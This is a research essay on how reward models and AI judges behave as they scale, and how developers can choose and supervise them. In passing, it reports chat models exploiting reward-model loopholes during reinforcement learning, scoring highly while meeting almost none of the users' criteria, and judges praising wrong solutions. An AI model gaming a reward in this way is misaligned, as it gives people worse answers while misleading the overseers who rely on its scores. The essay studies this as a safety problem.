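A larger model may also do worse because of a different base model, different preference pairs, badly chosen settings or an unlucky training run. These differences often matter more than size, and they probably explain the drop in Skywork's first pair of reward models. They explain InternLM2's drop less well, because its developers describe training the 7B and 20B models the same way.

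These differences are easy to miss when two models share a name. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) presents 7B and 32B judges as one series, but only the 32B judge's training data includes a set of comparisons built from questions with checkable answers. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes Skywork's 8B and 27B reward models as differing "primarily in backbone scale", but they have different base models.

### Data and size in the WorldPM study

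Wang and colleagues measured both effects on the same Chatbot Arena votes. Before choosing StackExchange as their source, they trained Qwen2.5 7B separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The Reddit model predicted 55.1% of the votes, the Quora model 60.2% and the StackExchange model 62.8%, a spread of 7.7 points at the same model size.

Part of that spread probably comes from wrong or careless labels. When the researchers removed pairs on which a 72B reward model disagreed with the forum's voters, the Quora model improved on every benchmark, but the StackExchange model gained little. The ranking of sources also depends on the test. The Reddit model beat the Quora model on RewardBench, 77.0 to 69.0, but did worse on Arena votes.

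The table compares 7B and 72B models to show the effect of size. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned these models on the same preference data, without first training them on StackExchange. Accuracy is in per cent, after style control.

| Fine-tuning data | Pairs | Arena votes, 7B | Arena votes, 72B | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 63.3 | 64.8 | 71.0 | 69.9 |
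| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 63.2 | 65.1 | 71.8 | 72.8 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 66.2 | 68.1 | 79.0 | 79.4 |

On Arena votes, the 72B model scores 1.4 to 2 points higher than the 7B model with every training set. Replacing HelpSteer2 with RLHFlow adds about 3 points at either size, so a 7B model trained on RLHFlow beats a 72B model trained on either of the other sets. Someone who compared those two models without checking their training data would report inverse scaling.

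The comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of data, because RLHFlow has more than 100 times as many pairs as HelpSteer2 and Reddit was an unusually poor source for this purpose. But the gain from model size is only 2 points, so even a modest difference in data could cancel it.

### RM-R1's claim about scalar models

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest that the training method determines whether size helps. They point out that the smaller InternLM2 and Skywork scalar models outperform the larger ones, and report that their own generative reward models improve steadily from 7B to 32B.

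RM-R1 is trained in two stages. First, a Qwen2.5 chat model learns to explain why one answer is better than another by imitating about 8,700 explanations written by stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Then, in reinforcement learning, it judges more pairs of answers and receives a reward of 1 for choosing the answer labelled as better and −1 for choosing the other.

The prompt instructs the model to classify each question before judging the answers. If the question needs reasoning, such as a mathematics problem, the model solves it and checks both answers against its own solution. If the question is ordinary chat, the model writes a rubric with weighted criteria and uses it to compare the answers. A second series of RM-R1 models skips the first training stage because it starts from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason.

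The table gives scores on the study's three benchmarks for the scalar models and the first RM-R1 series.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 87.6 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 73.9 |
| InternLM2 20B | 90.2 | 68.3 | 62.9 | 73.8 |
| Skywork 8B | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 77.3 |
| Skywork 27B | 93.8 | 67.3 | 60.2 | 73.8 |
| RM-R1 7B | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
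| RM-R1 14B | 88.2 | 76.1 | 69.2 | 77.8 |
| RM-R1 32B | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

The averages here for InternLM2 20B and Skywork 8B differ slightly from the published averages (73.6 and 77.5), which don't match the individual scores. With the corrected averages, the two InternLM2 models are practically tied, and the larger one scores higher on two of the three benchmarks. The Skywork models have different base models, so the gap between them is weak evidence about the effect of size.

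RM-R1's own gains are substantial, but they don't show that size helps because the models reason. Testing that would require scalar models trained on the same data at the same three sizes, which the scaling analysis doesn't include. Chen and colleagues did use the same data to train a 32B version that gives only its verdict. It averaged 77.4, which is 3.8 points below RM-R1, so reasoning improved the score about as much as going from 14B to 32B. But results at one size can't show whether verdict-only models would also improve with size.

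Chen and colleagues also claim strong support for a scaling law, because the percentage improvement from their training rises roughly linearly with model size. They base the line on three sizes and extend it to 3B and 72B without testing either.

The benchmarks limit the claim further. RewardBench and RM-Bench mostly test correctness and safety. RMB covers general helpfulness, but most of its labels come from GPT-4. The 7B and 14B RM-R1 models scored almost the same on individual users' preferences.

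### Why Skywork's 27B model fell behind

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained the 8B and 27B models on the same 80,000 pairs, using half the learning rate for the 27B model. They also trained the same two base models on two other collections. The 27B model scored higher on RewardBench each time.

| Training data | 8B (Llama 3.1) | 27B (Gemma 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 pairs from an earlier project | 86.9 | 88.1 |
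| 378,000 pairs, before filtering | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| 80,000 pairs, after filtering | 92.5 | 93.8 |

The larger model scores about a point higher than the smaller one in each row, while scores at both sizes rise by nearly 6 points from the first row to the last.

The 27B model's poor results on RMB disappeared after retraining. After learning that some training prompts overlapped with RewardBench, Liu and colleagues removed about 5,000 pairs and retrained both models, this time using held-out pairs to decide when to stop. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same team, compared the retrained models. The 27B model led on six of seven benchmarks, including RMB (69.4 to 66.6) and Arena votes (63.6 to 62.2).

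The 27B model's RMB score is therefore 9 points higher than in the RM-R1 study. Both studies give InternLM2 20B 62.9 on RMB, which suggests they scored it the same way. Different scoring could still account for some of the increase, but the small change in data and the new stopping rule more likely reversed the order of the two sizes. The retrained 27B model's lead on RM-Bench is less certain, because the 8B model's score includes a suspicious 70.5 on the easy pairs, below its 74.2 on the normal ones. Every other model in that table scores higher on the easy pairs than on the normal ones.

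The training data also gave the 27B model little chance to use its extra capacity on matters of taste. Nearly three-quarters of the 80,000 pairs came from the Magpie collections, in which language models write both the prompts and the answers. About half of the Magpie pairs are mathematics, and only 794 are creative writing. An 8B reward model called ArmoRM chose the preferred answer in every Magpie pair, so the 27B model was mostly trained to agree with a smaller model. Having so little creative writing in the training data is enough to explain the weak results on creative writing, without model size being a factor.

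### Scalar models that improve with size

The second Skywork series comes closest to a controlled comparison, because Liu and colleagues used the same 26 million selected pairs and the same penalty for every model in the table.

| Base model | Size | Arena votes | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 65.3 | 70.9 |
| | 1.7B | 67.6 | 75.2 |
| | 4B | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| | 8B | 70.6 | 79.3 |
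| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 66.6 | 72.3 |
| | 3B | 69.1 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 77.3 | 85.8 |

Accuracy on both measures rises at every step, so scalar models can improve with size on pooled human preferences. But the largest of these models is 8B, and the drops in InternLM2 and the first Skywork series appeared above 7B or 8B. The base model also matters in the table. At 8B, Llama 3.1 scores 6.7 points higher than Qwen3 on Arena votes, which is more than Qwen3 gains from a thirteenfold increase in size.

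No base model is best for every purpose. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and found that Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models consistently beat Llama 3 models of similar size. On RewardBench, all the models scored about 90 to 95% on ordinary chat, so most of the differences came from harder chat, safety and reasoning. They also found that training on example answers helps, but the usual alignment steps after it lower the reward model's score by 3 to 5%.

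The second series probably owes much of its success to how its training pairs were selected. Adding 12 million unselected pairs to an early Skywork model's training data did not improve its score, but adding selected pairs kept raising it. Adding some of the rejected pairs with their labels reversed also helped, which suggests that many public preference labels are wrong, at least by the benchmarks' standards.

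Human labels also varied greatly in how much they helped. Training on labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised a starting model's average from 71.0 to 71.4. The average reached 74.2 when annotators also had guidelines for each pair, search engines and AI assistants to help them check.

The same selection may remove individual taste. The pipeline keeps a pair if the current reward model agrees with its label; otherwise, AI judges decide. A label from a user who prefers the less popular answer for good personal reasons looks much like an annotator's mistake. That could be one reason the Llama-based models rose from 66.6% to 77.3% on Arena votes between 1B and 8B, while the series gained only 1.5 points on individual preferences in Ma and colleagues' test.

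### What InternLM2's developers disclose

The 7B and 20B InternLM2 reward models seem to have been trained in much the same way. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), each started from a chat model of the same size that had been trained on example answers but not yet with reinforcement learning. The report lists one set of training settings for reward models, with up to 2.4 million preference pairs, one pass through the data, and a learning rate that falls from 0.00001 to 0.000005. InternLM released three sizes partly to help researchers study how reward models scale.

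The 20B model started with only a small advantage. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, its chat model scored 66.5 and the 7B one 63.8. This narrow gap could explain a small gain from size, but not a drop of almost 8 points on users' questions about society.

Three details of the training might affect the larger and smaller models differently. One is the system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. During training, different system prompts told the reward model which kind of preference to apply, so that one model could handle conflicting standards. InternLM left these prompts out of its RewardBench tests to make the comparison with other models fair. If the 20B model learned to depend on them more than the smaller model did, its score would drop more without them. Rerunning the personal-preference test on both models with suitable prompts would check this.

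During reinforcement learning, chat models found ways to earn high scores with bad answers, so the developers patched the reward models by adding pairs that taught them to reject those answers. They found that 20 to 100 pairs could fix one such loophole, and they collected thousands over three rounds. Each reward model was the same size as the chat model it trained, so the 7B and 20B reward models may also have received different patches. The technical report doesn't say whether they did, or whether the released reward models include the patches.

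The third detail is the penalty. InternLM2 used a modified version that concentrates training on pairs the model finds difficult. If P is the probability the model gives to the labelled answer, the penalty is

−[1 − 2 × max(0, P − ½)]² × ln(P)

If a model gives the better answer a 95% probability and the label is right, the ordinary penalty is 0.05 and the modified one is 0.0005. If the label is wrong, the model has given the labeled answer a probability of only 5%, and both penalties are 3.0. The modified penalty therefore makes wrong labels count far more relative to right ones, especially for a model that is often confident. This could hurt a larger model more if it is confident more often.

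The available test doesn't support InternLM2's penalty as a major cause of the drops. When Liu and colleagues tried it on their 27B model, the model scored 93.4 on RewardBench, compared with 93.8 for the ordinary version. However, their pairs were carefully selected, and InternLM2's much larger collection may contain more errors.

### How a larger model can learn less from the same labels

Even the ordinary Bradley–Terry penalty makes a confident model vulnerable to wrong labels. The correction after each pair is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave to the label. If a model is 95% sure of the better answer, a wrong label therefore produces a correction 19 times as large as a right one (0.95 versus 0.05). Over many similar pairs, the right labels outweigh the wrong ones, but with few pairs, a model with enough capacity can reduce its penalty by memorizing the wrong labels.

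In an invented example, a general rule learned from the data gives the right answer on 90% of new pairs for a small model and 92% for a large one. A quarter of the training labels are wrong. Sometimes a model ignores the rule and copies the label of a similar pair it has memorized, which is right 75% of the time. If the small model does this for 10% of new pairs and the large one for 40%, their accuracies are

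small: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 75% = 88.5%

large: 0.6 × 92% + 0.4 × 75% = 85.2%

The larger model has learned the better rule and still makes more mistakes.

In WorldPM, the 72B model did 1.1 points worse than the 7B model in mathematics after fine-tuning on only 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, but 1 point better after fine-tuning on 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. It also led by 77.2 to 71.6 when Wang and colleagues trained both models on StackExchange before using HelpSteer2. A shortage of preference data explains this pattern more naturally than a harmful effect of size, although the 1.1-point drop is small and may be chance. Noise is unlikely to be the main problem with HelpSteer2, because its labels are fairly careful.

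This explanation fits InternLM2 less well, since 2.4 million pairs is a lot. It would apply only if very few of those pairs resembled the questions in the personal-preference test.

Training settings chosen for a model of one size can also hurt the performance of a model of another size. A learning rate that is too high lets each batch of labels overwrite knowledge from earlier training, while one that is too low leaves the model undertrained. Larger models often need lower rates, which may be why Skywork halved the rate for its 27B model. InternLM2's starting rate was ten times Skywork's 27B rate, but the two projects used different batches and amounts of data, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

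Learning rate and number of passes seem to have little effect on accuracy within a normal range. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports accuracies between 80.8 and 81.4% for four combinations of the two with a Gemma reward model. The test pairs were like the ones in training, and differences might be larger on unfamiliar pairs. Still, a poor learning rate alone probably wouldn't lower accuracy by 8 points unless it was far from the best one.

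### What a controlled sweep would need

A sweep to separate these causes would follow the earlier checklist for comparing three sizes and start all three models from the same stage of chat training. It should also vary the amount of data, for example 7,000, 30,000 and 100,000 pairs, because too few labels can hurt the larger model.

If the larger model catches up as the data grows, the problem was too few labels, and if it catches up once researchers tune its training settings separately, the problem was poor settings. To test the effect of noise, researchers could reverse a known share of the labels and see which model size's performance falls more. A drop that remains at every amount of data, with good settings and in repeated runs, would be much better evidence that size itself is responsible.

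Such a sweep is feasible at moderate sizes. In the Gemma study, training on about 100,000 pairs took 12 GPU-hours for a 2B model and 36 for a 7B one. At the same rate per parameter, a 20B model would take about 100. Trying three learning rates for each size and amount of data, then repeating the best setting twice with new random seeds, would take 45 runs and about 1,000 GPU-hours, which is a little over five days on eight GPUs. Testing label noise would add to that total, as would including a 70B model, which would take roughly 360 GPU-hours per full run.

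The test sets should include questions with checkable answers, pooled preferences and individual preferences, with and without user profiles. If the larger model did worse on all of them, its training would be the first thing to suspect. If it did worse only on individual preferences, the training pairs could still be responsible, because data that represents a whole group does little to teach a model how people differ. The sweep should therefore include a version trained on individual users' choices, with each user's profile in the input.

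## Choosing and supervising judges as models grow

A judge's mistakes matter more when developers use its scores to select answers or train models than when they test it on a fixed set of pairs. An overrated answer is more likely to win than a fairly rated one, so the more answers a judge ranks, the more often the top-ranked answer is one it overrated.

### Selection with an imperfect judge

Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, approximate how much best-of-N sampling gains over picking an answer at random:

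gain ≈ ρ × σ × c × √(ln N)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true quality, c is a constant close to 1, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. In the table, σ and c are both 1. The table also gives the pairwise accuracy for each ρ, assuming scores and quality follow normal distributions.

| Judge | ρ | Pairwise accuracy | Gain from 16 answers | Gain from 256 answers |
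|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 100% | 1.67 | 2.35 |
| Weak | 0.3 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Misleading | −0.1 | 47% | −0.17 | −0.24 |

A judge that is right only 60% of the time still gains half a standard deviation when it picks from 16 answers. The misleading judge does worse than a random pick, and its picks get worse as it is given more answers.

Zhang and He measured ρ on five kinds of personal writing, including headlines, abstracts and product reviews, with 20 or 30 users for each. A 4B language model wrote 30 drafts per prompt, and 1.5B reward models ranked them. They measured a draft's true quality by how much its wording overlapped with what the user had written, so the experiment tests imitation more than preference. It used only one size of reward model. The table shows the average across the five tasks, with the range in brackets.

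| Reward model | Users with correlation below 0.1 | Other users' prompts with negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all users | 11% (0–33%) | 31% (4–46%) |
| One model per user | 15% (0–25%) | 25% (17–37%) |
| One model per user, also predicting its own error | 0% | 6% (0–22%) |

For scholarly paper titles, the shared model's correlation averaged 0.30 on 54% of prompts and −0.26 on the other 46%. These nearly cancel, giving an overall average of about 0.04, and the model's picks were no better than random.

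Some of the negative correlations must be due to chance. If a judge's scores were unrelated to quality, half of all prompts would show a negative correlation, typically of about 0.15 with 30 drafts. The observed correlations are larger, so the shared model probably gave the worse drafts higher scores on some prompts.

Predicting its own error helps a reward model because training then puts less weight on drafts whose quality it can't predict. With 30 drafts to choose from, these models achieved 51 to 84% of the improvement possible with perfect selection. Their overall correlation could still mislead a developer, because best-of-N sampling only compares answers to the same prompt. On headlines, the correlation was 0.92 across all drafts but averaged only about 0.47 among drafts for the same prompt.

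### Accuracy and usefulness on Personalized RewardBench

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the reward models that picked the right answer most often were the most useful. A 0.5B chat model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each reward model chose one. The researchers then trained the chat model against each reward model with reinforcement learning. A 32B judge, given the user's true rubric, graded the results from 0 to 1. The table shows scores averaged across the three domains.

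| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-16 score | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |

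InternLM2 20B came last of the six both times. The 1.8B model came second both times, despite having by far the lowest accuracy. On art and entertainment, it picked the right answer in fewer than half of the pairs but had the highest best-of-16 score.

The rank correlation between accuracy and usefulness was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues stress that an earlier personal benchmark reached at most 0.14. But with six models, a rank correlation must reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Most of the mismatch also comes from one model, InternLM2 1.8B, and leaving it out raises the correlations to 0.7 and 0.9. Accuracy on this benchmark may therefore predict usefulness better than the published correlations suggest, though with occasional large errors.

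Length could explain this miss, though nobody has tested it. The benchmark's answers share a word limit, so a bias toward long answers would have helped the 1.8B model little there. The chat model's own 16 answers probably varied more in length, and a longer answer has more room to cover the points on a rubric.

The 20B model's results also show that a judge can be useful for selecting answers but harmful in training. Its best-of-16 picks beat the original chat model in every domain. After reinforcement learning with it as the reward model, the chat model's score fell from 0.123 to 0.007 on art and from 0.138 to 0.009 on society, but rose on lifestyle. Skywork 8B produced the same pattern. Scores that close to zero suggest that the chat model had learned to give answers that the reward model scored highly but that met almost none of the users' criteria.

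Ma and colleagues switched off the penalty for moving far from the original model, which is normally used to prevent this kind of failure. The results are weak evidence about size in general, since the best size was 7B for InternLM2 and 1B for Skywork.

### How far to optimise

Optimisation often helps at first and then does harm, but Zhang and He's formula predicts only a steady gain or a steady loss. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that true reward first rises with the square root of the distance between the optimised model and the original, then stalls or falls. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the peak depends on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

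They measure the distance as K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' distributions of answers. For best-of-N sampling, K is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which comes to 1.8 for 16 answers and 4.5 for 256. In their simplified theory, a reward model learns about answers only from M comparisons, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. The gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

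Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation has no more information to use. If a judge knows 20 of Ines's past choices and p is 0.1, the logarithm is ln 5, or about 1.6. Best-of-N sampling reaches that value at about 12 answers, so within this theory, ranking hundreds of answers for Ines would not raise the limit on the gain.

A 70B reward model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons in place of people. Reward models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters learned from these labels and then chose among as many as 8,192 answers to new prompts. At each size, the peak gain grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. This curve explained 97 to 99% of the variation, and it still fitted well when random noise changed a third of the labels. Ignoring constants, the curve implies that 500 times as many comparisons raise the peak gain by only about 40%.

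The limit applies to reward models of any size only because the theory assumes that they start with no knowledge of what people like. A larger language model has some of that knowledge from its earlier training, so it may need fewer comparisons. The labels also came from a single consistent scorer, so Aouad and colleagues show how limited data restricts optimisation towards one taste, and leave open what happens when the people who label the data disagree.

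### When a panel of judges helps

Developers often combine several judges in the hope that their errors cancel out, but that works only if the errors differ. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two raters' scores.

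| Criterion | Two people | Two AI judges | An AI judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Task quality meant meeting requirements that a rater could verify. Mukherjee and colleagues call the other two criteria, hallucinations (invented facts) and acceptability, subjective. That label is debatable for hallucinations, but people agreed about them no more than about acceptability. On both criteria, the AI judges agreed with one another as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed much less with people. On a separate set of health questions, where judges chose the better of two answers, agreement beyond chance was 0.45 between AI judges and 0.13 between AI judges and people.

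Judges may also agree with each other more as they become more capable. Among 14 judges scoring the health questions, the leading commercial models and some open ones formed a group whose scores had an average similarity of 0.27, where 1 means identical patterns. A group of mid-tier models averaged 0.11. But model size didn't explain the pattern well, and each of the three most similar pairs contained models from two different developers.

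More similar scores don't necessarily mean more similar errors, because two judges' scores also become more alike when both judges improve. In this study, the leading commercial models agreed with people more than the other judges did, with a correlation of 0.13 compared with 0.07 to 0.08. A developer could test whether errors converge as models grow by comparing the judges only on the cases they get wrong. *LLMAdBench* gives reason to worry about shared errors, since most of its panel agreed with one another but the panel's vote often differed from people's choices.

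A standard formula shows what a panel can achieve. If each of k judges has a correlation of r with the target and s with every other judge, their average score has a correlation with the target of

r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × s)

As k grows, this approaches r/√s. In the next table, the target is the average of two human raters' scores. The correlations for one judge, five judges and one more person are converted from angles that Mukherjee and colleagues report, and the limits come from the formula.

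| Criterion | One AI judge | Five AI judges | Limit for AI judges | One more person | Limit for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

A panel helps on all three criteria. On task quality, two AI judges were enough to match one more person. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of AI judges would match one more person on the subjective criteria, but they assume that the benefit of each added judge shrinks by a constant factor. Under the formula, the benefit shrinks more slowly, and the limit for AI judges is just below one person on acceptability and just above one person on hallucinations.

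People's individual quirks average out, so a larger human panel keeps getting closer to the target, but AI judges share a bias that averaging doesn't remove. A panel of AI judges is therefore a good way to reduce random error, especially on checkable criteria, but a poor substitute for asking more people about taste. Before paying for a panel of AI judges, a developer can estimate r and s from a few hundred labelled answers. Buying judges from different companies doesn't guarantee a low s.

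### A procedure for choosing a judge

The first step is to test candidate judges on the job they will do. For best-of-N sampling, the developer has the language model write several answers to each of a few hundred prompts and collects labels from the people whose preferences matter. The judges then rank the same answers. The developer compares the judges on the average within-prompt correlation between their rankings and the labels, and looks for groups of prompts where this correlation is negative.

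A fair comparison between AI judges and people measures both against the same raters. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the judges' correlation on task quality rose from 0.42 to 0.52 when they were compared with the average of three raters. That 0.52 isn't comparable to the 0.47 correlation between two people, because an average is easier to match than one person's scores. Against the same two raters, a held-out person correlated better than the judges did.

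Compute time is seldom a reason to choose a small scalar reward model for best-of-N sampling. In Zhang and He's tests, writing a draft took about 1,500 milliseconds and scoring it took 2.3 milliseconds. A reward model ten times as large would add less than 2% to the time per draft if scoring time grew in proportion to model size. Judges that write out their reasoning take far longer, particularly if they compare every pair of answers.

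Next, the developer gives each judge a rubric for a shared standard, or a short statement of what the person wants when judging for an individual, since raw histories have helped little and a rubric predicted from them has helped more. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 with different information about a sample of PRISM users. Accuracy was 62.4% with no information, 63.3% with demographic facts such as age and job, and 64.2% with the user's own description of how an AI should answer. It reached 66.2% when o3 had that description, the user's stated priorities and a persona inferred from past choices. Asking people what they want takes little effort, and here their descriptions improved accuracy more than demographic facts did.

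If the judge still falls short, the developer can train it on human labels, using labels from several people for each pair to predict a group's preferences, or many choices from each person to predict individual taste. Repeated labels let the judge learn that people split 60/40 on a pair, rather than only the majority choice, which is how small fine-tuned encoders predicted disagreement better than much larger models on most labelling tasks.

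The amount of data per user matters a great deal. Zhang and He's best reward models improved headlines by about 40% over random selection with each user's full training history, but by only about 2% with a tenth of it.

Fine-tuning can also change how a judge uses the scale without making it agree much more with people. On the health questions, Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned three open models with 24B to 32B parameters. The models began to use as much of the scale as people did, but their correlation with people rose only from 0.08 to 0.13, and on completeness it fell. Adding human-scored examples to the prompt of a trained 24B model brought its correlation to 0.18, above GPT-5.5's 0.12. A developer should therefore retest every criterion after training and try adding examples to the prompt.

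The judge's report should include its verdict, how divided people are likely to be, and its accuracy for each group. Zhang and colleagues sorted PRISM users into groups with similar preferences and found that their 8B judge's accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across the groups. If the report gave only an overall figure of 65%, people in the lowest-scoring groups would not know that the judge is less accurate for them.

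Human reviewers should judge the cases that people disagree on, but one reviewer isn't enough. If the public splits 60/40, one randomly chosen person agrees with the majority 60% of the time, and a majority vote of nine people matches it only 73% of the time. When a question has no single right answer, it is often more sensible to record the split, or to ask the user which kind of answer they prefer, than to pay for a vote.

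Reviewers also need a random sample of the cases where the judge is confident, because reviewing only disagreements would miss a preference that all the judges share. If the judge is wrong in 2% of these cases, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one error.

Once the judge is in use, people should compare new answers with the original model's at regular intervals during optimisation. If the judge's scores keep rising while people's ratings level off, the developer should stop optimising or collect new labels. A developer who replaces the judge with a larger or newer one should repeat the same tests and run the old judge on the same answers for comparison.

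### Checking work that has a right answer

The case for larger judges is clearest when answers can be checked for correctness. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had judges with 7B to 70B parameters choose among ten answers to problems in mathematics, coding and following instructions. The score is the share of the possible improvement over the language model's default answer that a judge achieved, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means always choosing the best answer. SFR-Judge scored 0.04 at 8B, 0.01 at 12B and 0.17 at 70B. Skywork-Critic scored 0.04 at 8B and 0.18 at 70B.

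The two Skywork judges are only 4 points apart on RewardBench, so a fixed set of fairly easy pairs can understate as well as overstate the value of a larger judge.

The judge's size relative to the model it was checking mattered most in mathematics. On average, judges about a tenth the size of the model did more harm than good there, while relatively larger ones helped. Relative size made less difference for instruction following and none for code. These judges date from 2024, and current models are far better at mathematics and code, so the scores are out of date. The pattern still suggests that a judge of checkable work has to improve along with the models it supervises.

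Training a smaller model for a specific task can also produce a better judge. When judges had to guide solutions one step at a time, a 7B reward model trained to assess each step of a mathematical solution outscored the best 70B judge, 0.20 to 0.14.

Zhou and colleagues also had judges write criticism that the language model then used to revise its answer. This worked no better than the simpler alternatives with any of the judges. The judges sometimes praised a wrong solution because it was easy to follow, and sometimes complained about the style of a correct one, which led the model to change it to a wrong answer. Such criticism could mislead a human supervisor in the same way.

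### One taste, and the judging of research

On matters of taste, a more accurate judge can make answers less varied. Suppose a judge correctly predicts that 60% of people prefer an eight-week running plan to a short answer. Best-of-N sampling then selects the plan every time, and the 40% who want the short answer never see it. Reinforcement learning also pushes the model towards the plan. The minority's preference is lost because the developer maximises the score, even though the judge's prediction is correct.

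A larger judge that predicts the majority better would apply the majority's taste more consistently, while one whose preferences differ from the majority's, as AI judges' did on English scripts, would apply its own. Either effect grows if many developers use the same few judges to train their models. Developers can prevent this by conditioning the judge on the user or by offering more than one answer where people disagree.

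Research in AI safety is a harder case, because a judge that ranks proposals could influence which risks people study. The best model on TASTE agreed with researchers in 60% of pairs, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.3, and those pairs were the clearer ones. Such a judge could help narrow a long list, but it would also discard many good proposals, and if it applied the same preference to every list, it could keep a whole line of work from starting. Researchers are fallible too, so disagreement with them doesn't prove that the judge is wrong, but it is a reason to keep people in charge of the choice and to fund some proposals that the judge ranks low.

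For individual preferences, there is good evidence that these gaps come from missing information and unsuitable training, and that both can be fixed. Judges given the true rubric were nearly always right on Personalized RewardBench. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on PRISM, inferring a user's criteria before judging raised accuracy from 55.0% to 58.0% for Qwen3 8B and from 56.3% to 63.9% for o3, the stronger model. Their own 8B judge, trained for the task, did slightly better than o3 with this method.

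The reply is weaker for research. A developer can find out what Ines prefers by asking her, but no one can yet supply the correct rubric for which safety research will matter. Training on experts' choices can teach a judge to agree with experts, as Bao and colleagues' 14B model learned to agree with scientists, but the judge would also learn the experts' blind spots. Comparing the judge's rankings with the research's results years later would be a better test. A developer could prepare for it now by recording the rankings before the work begins, including those of proposals that people fund despite a low ranking.
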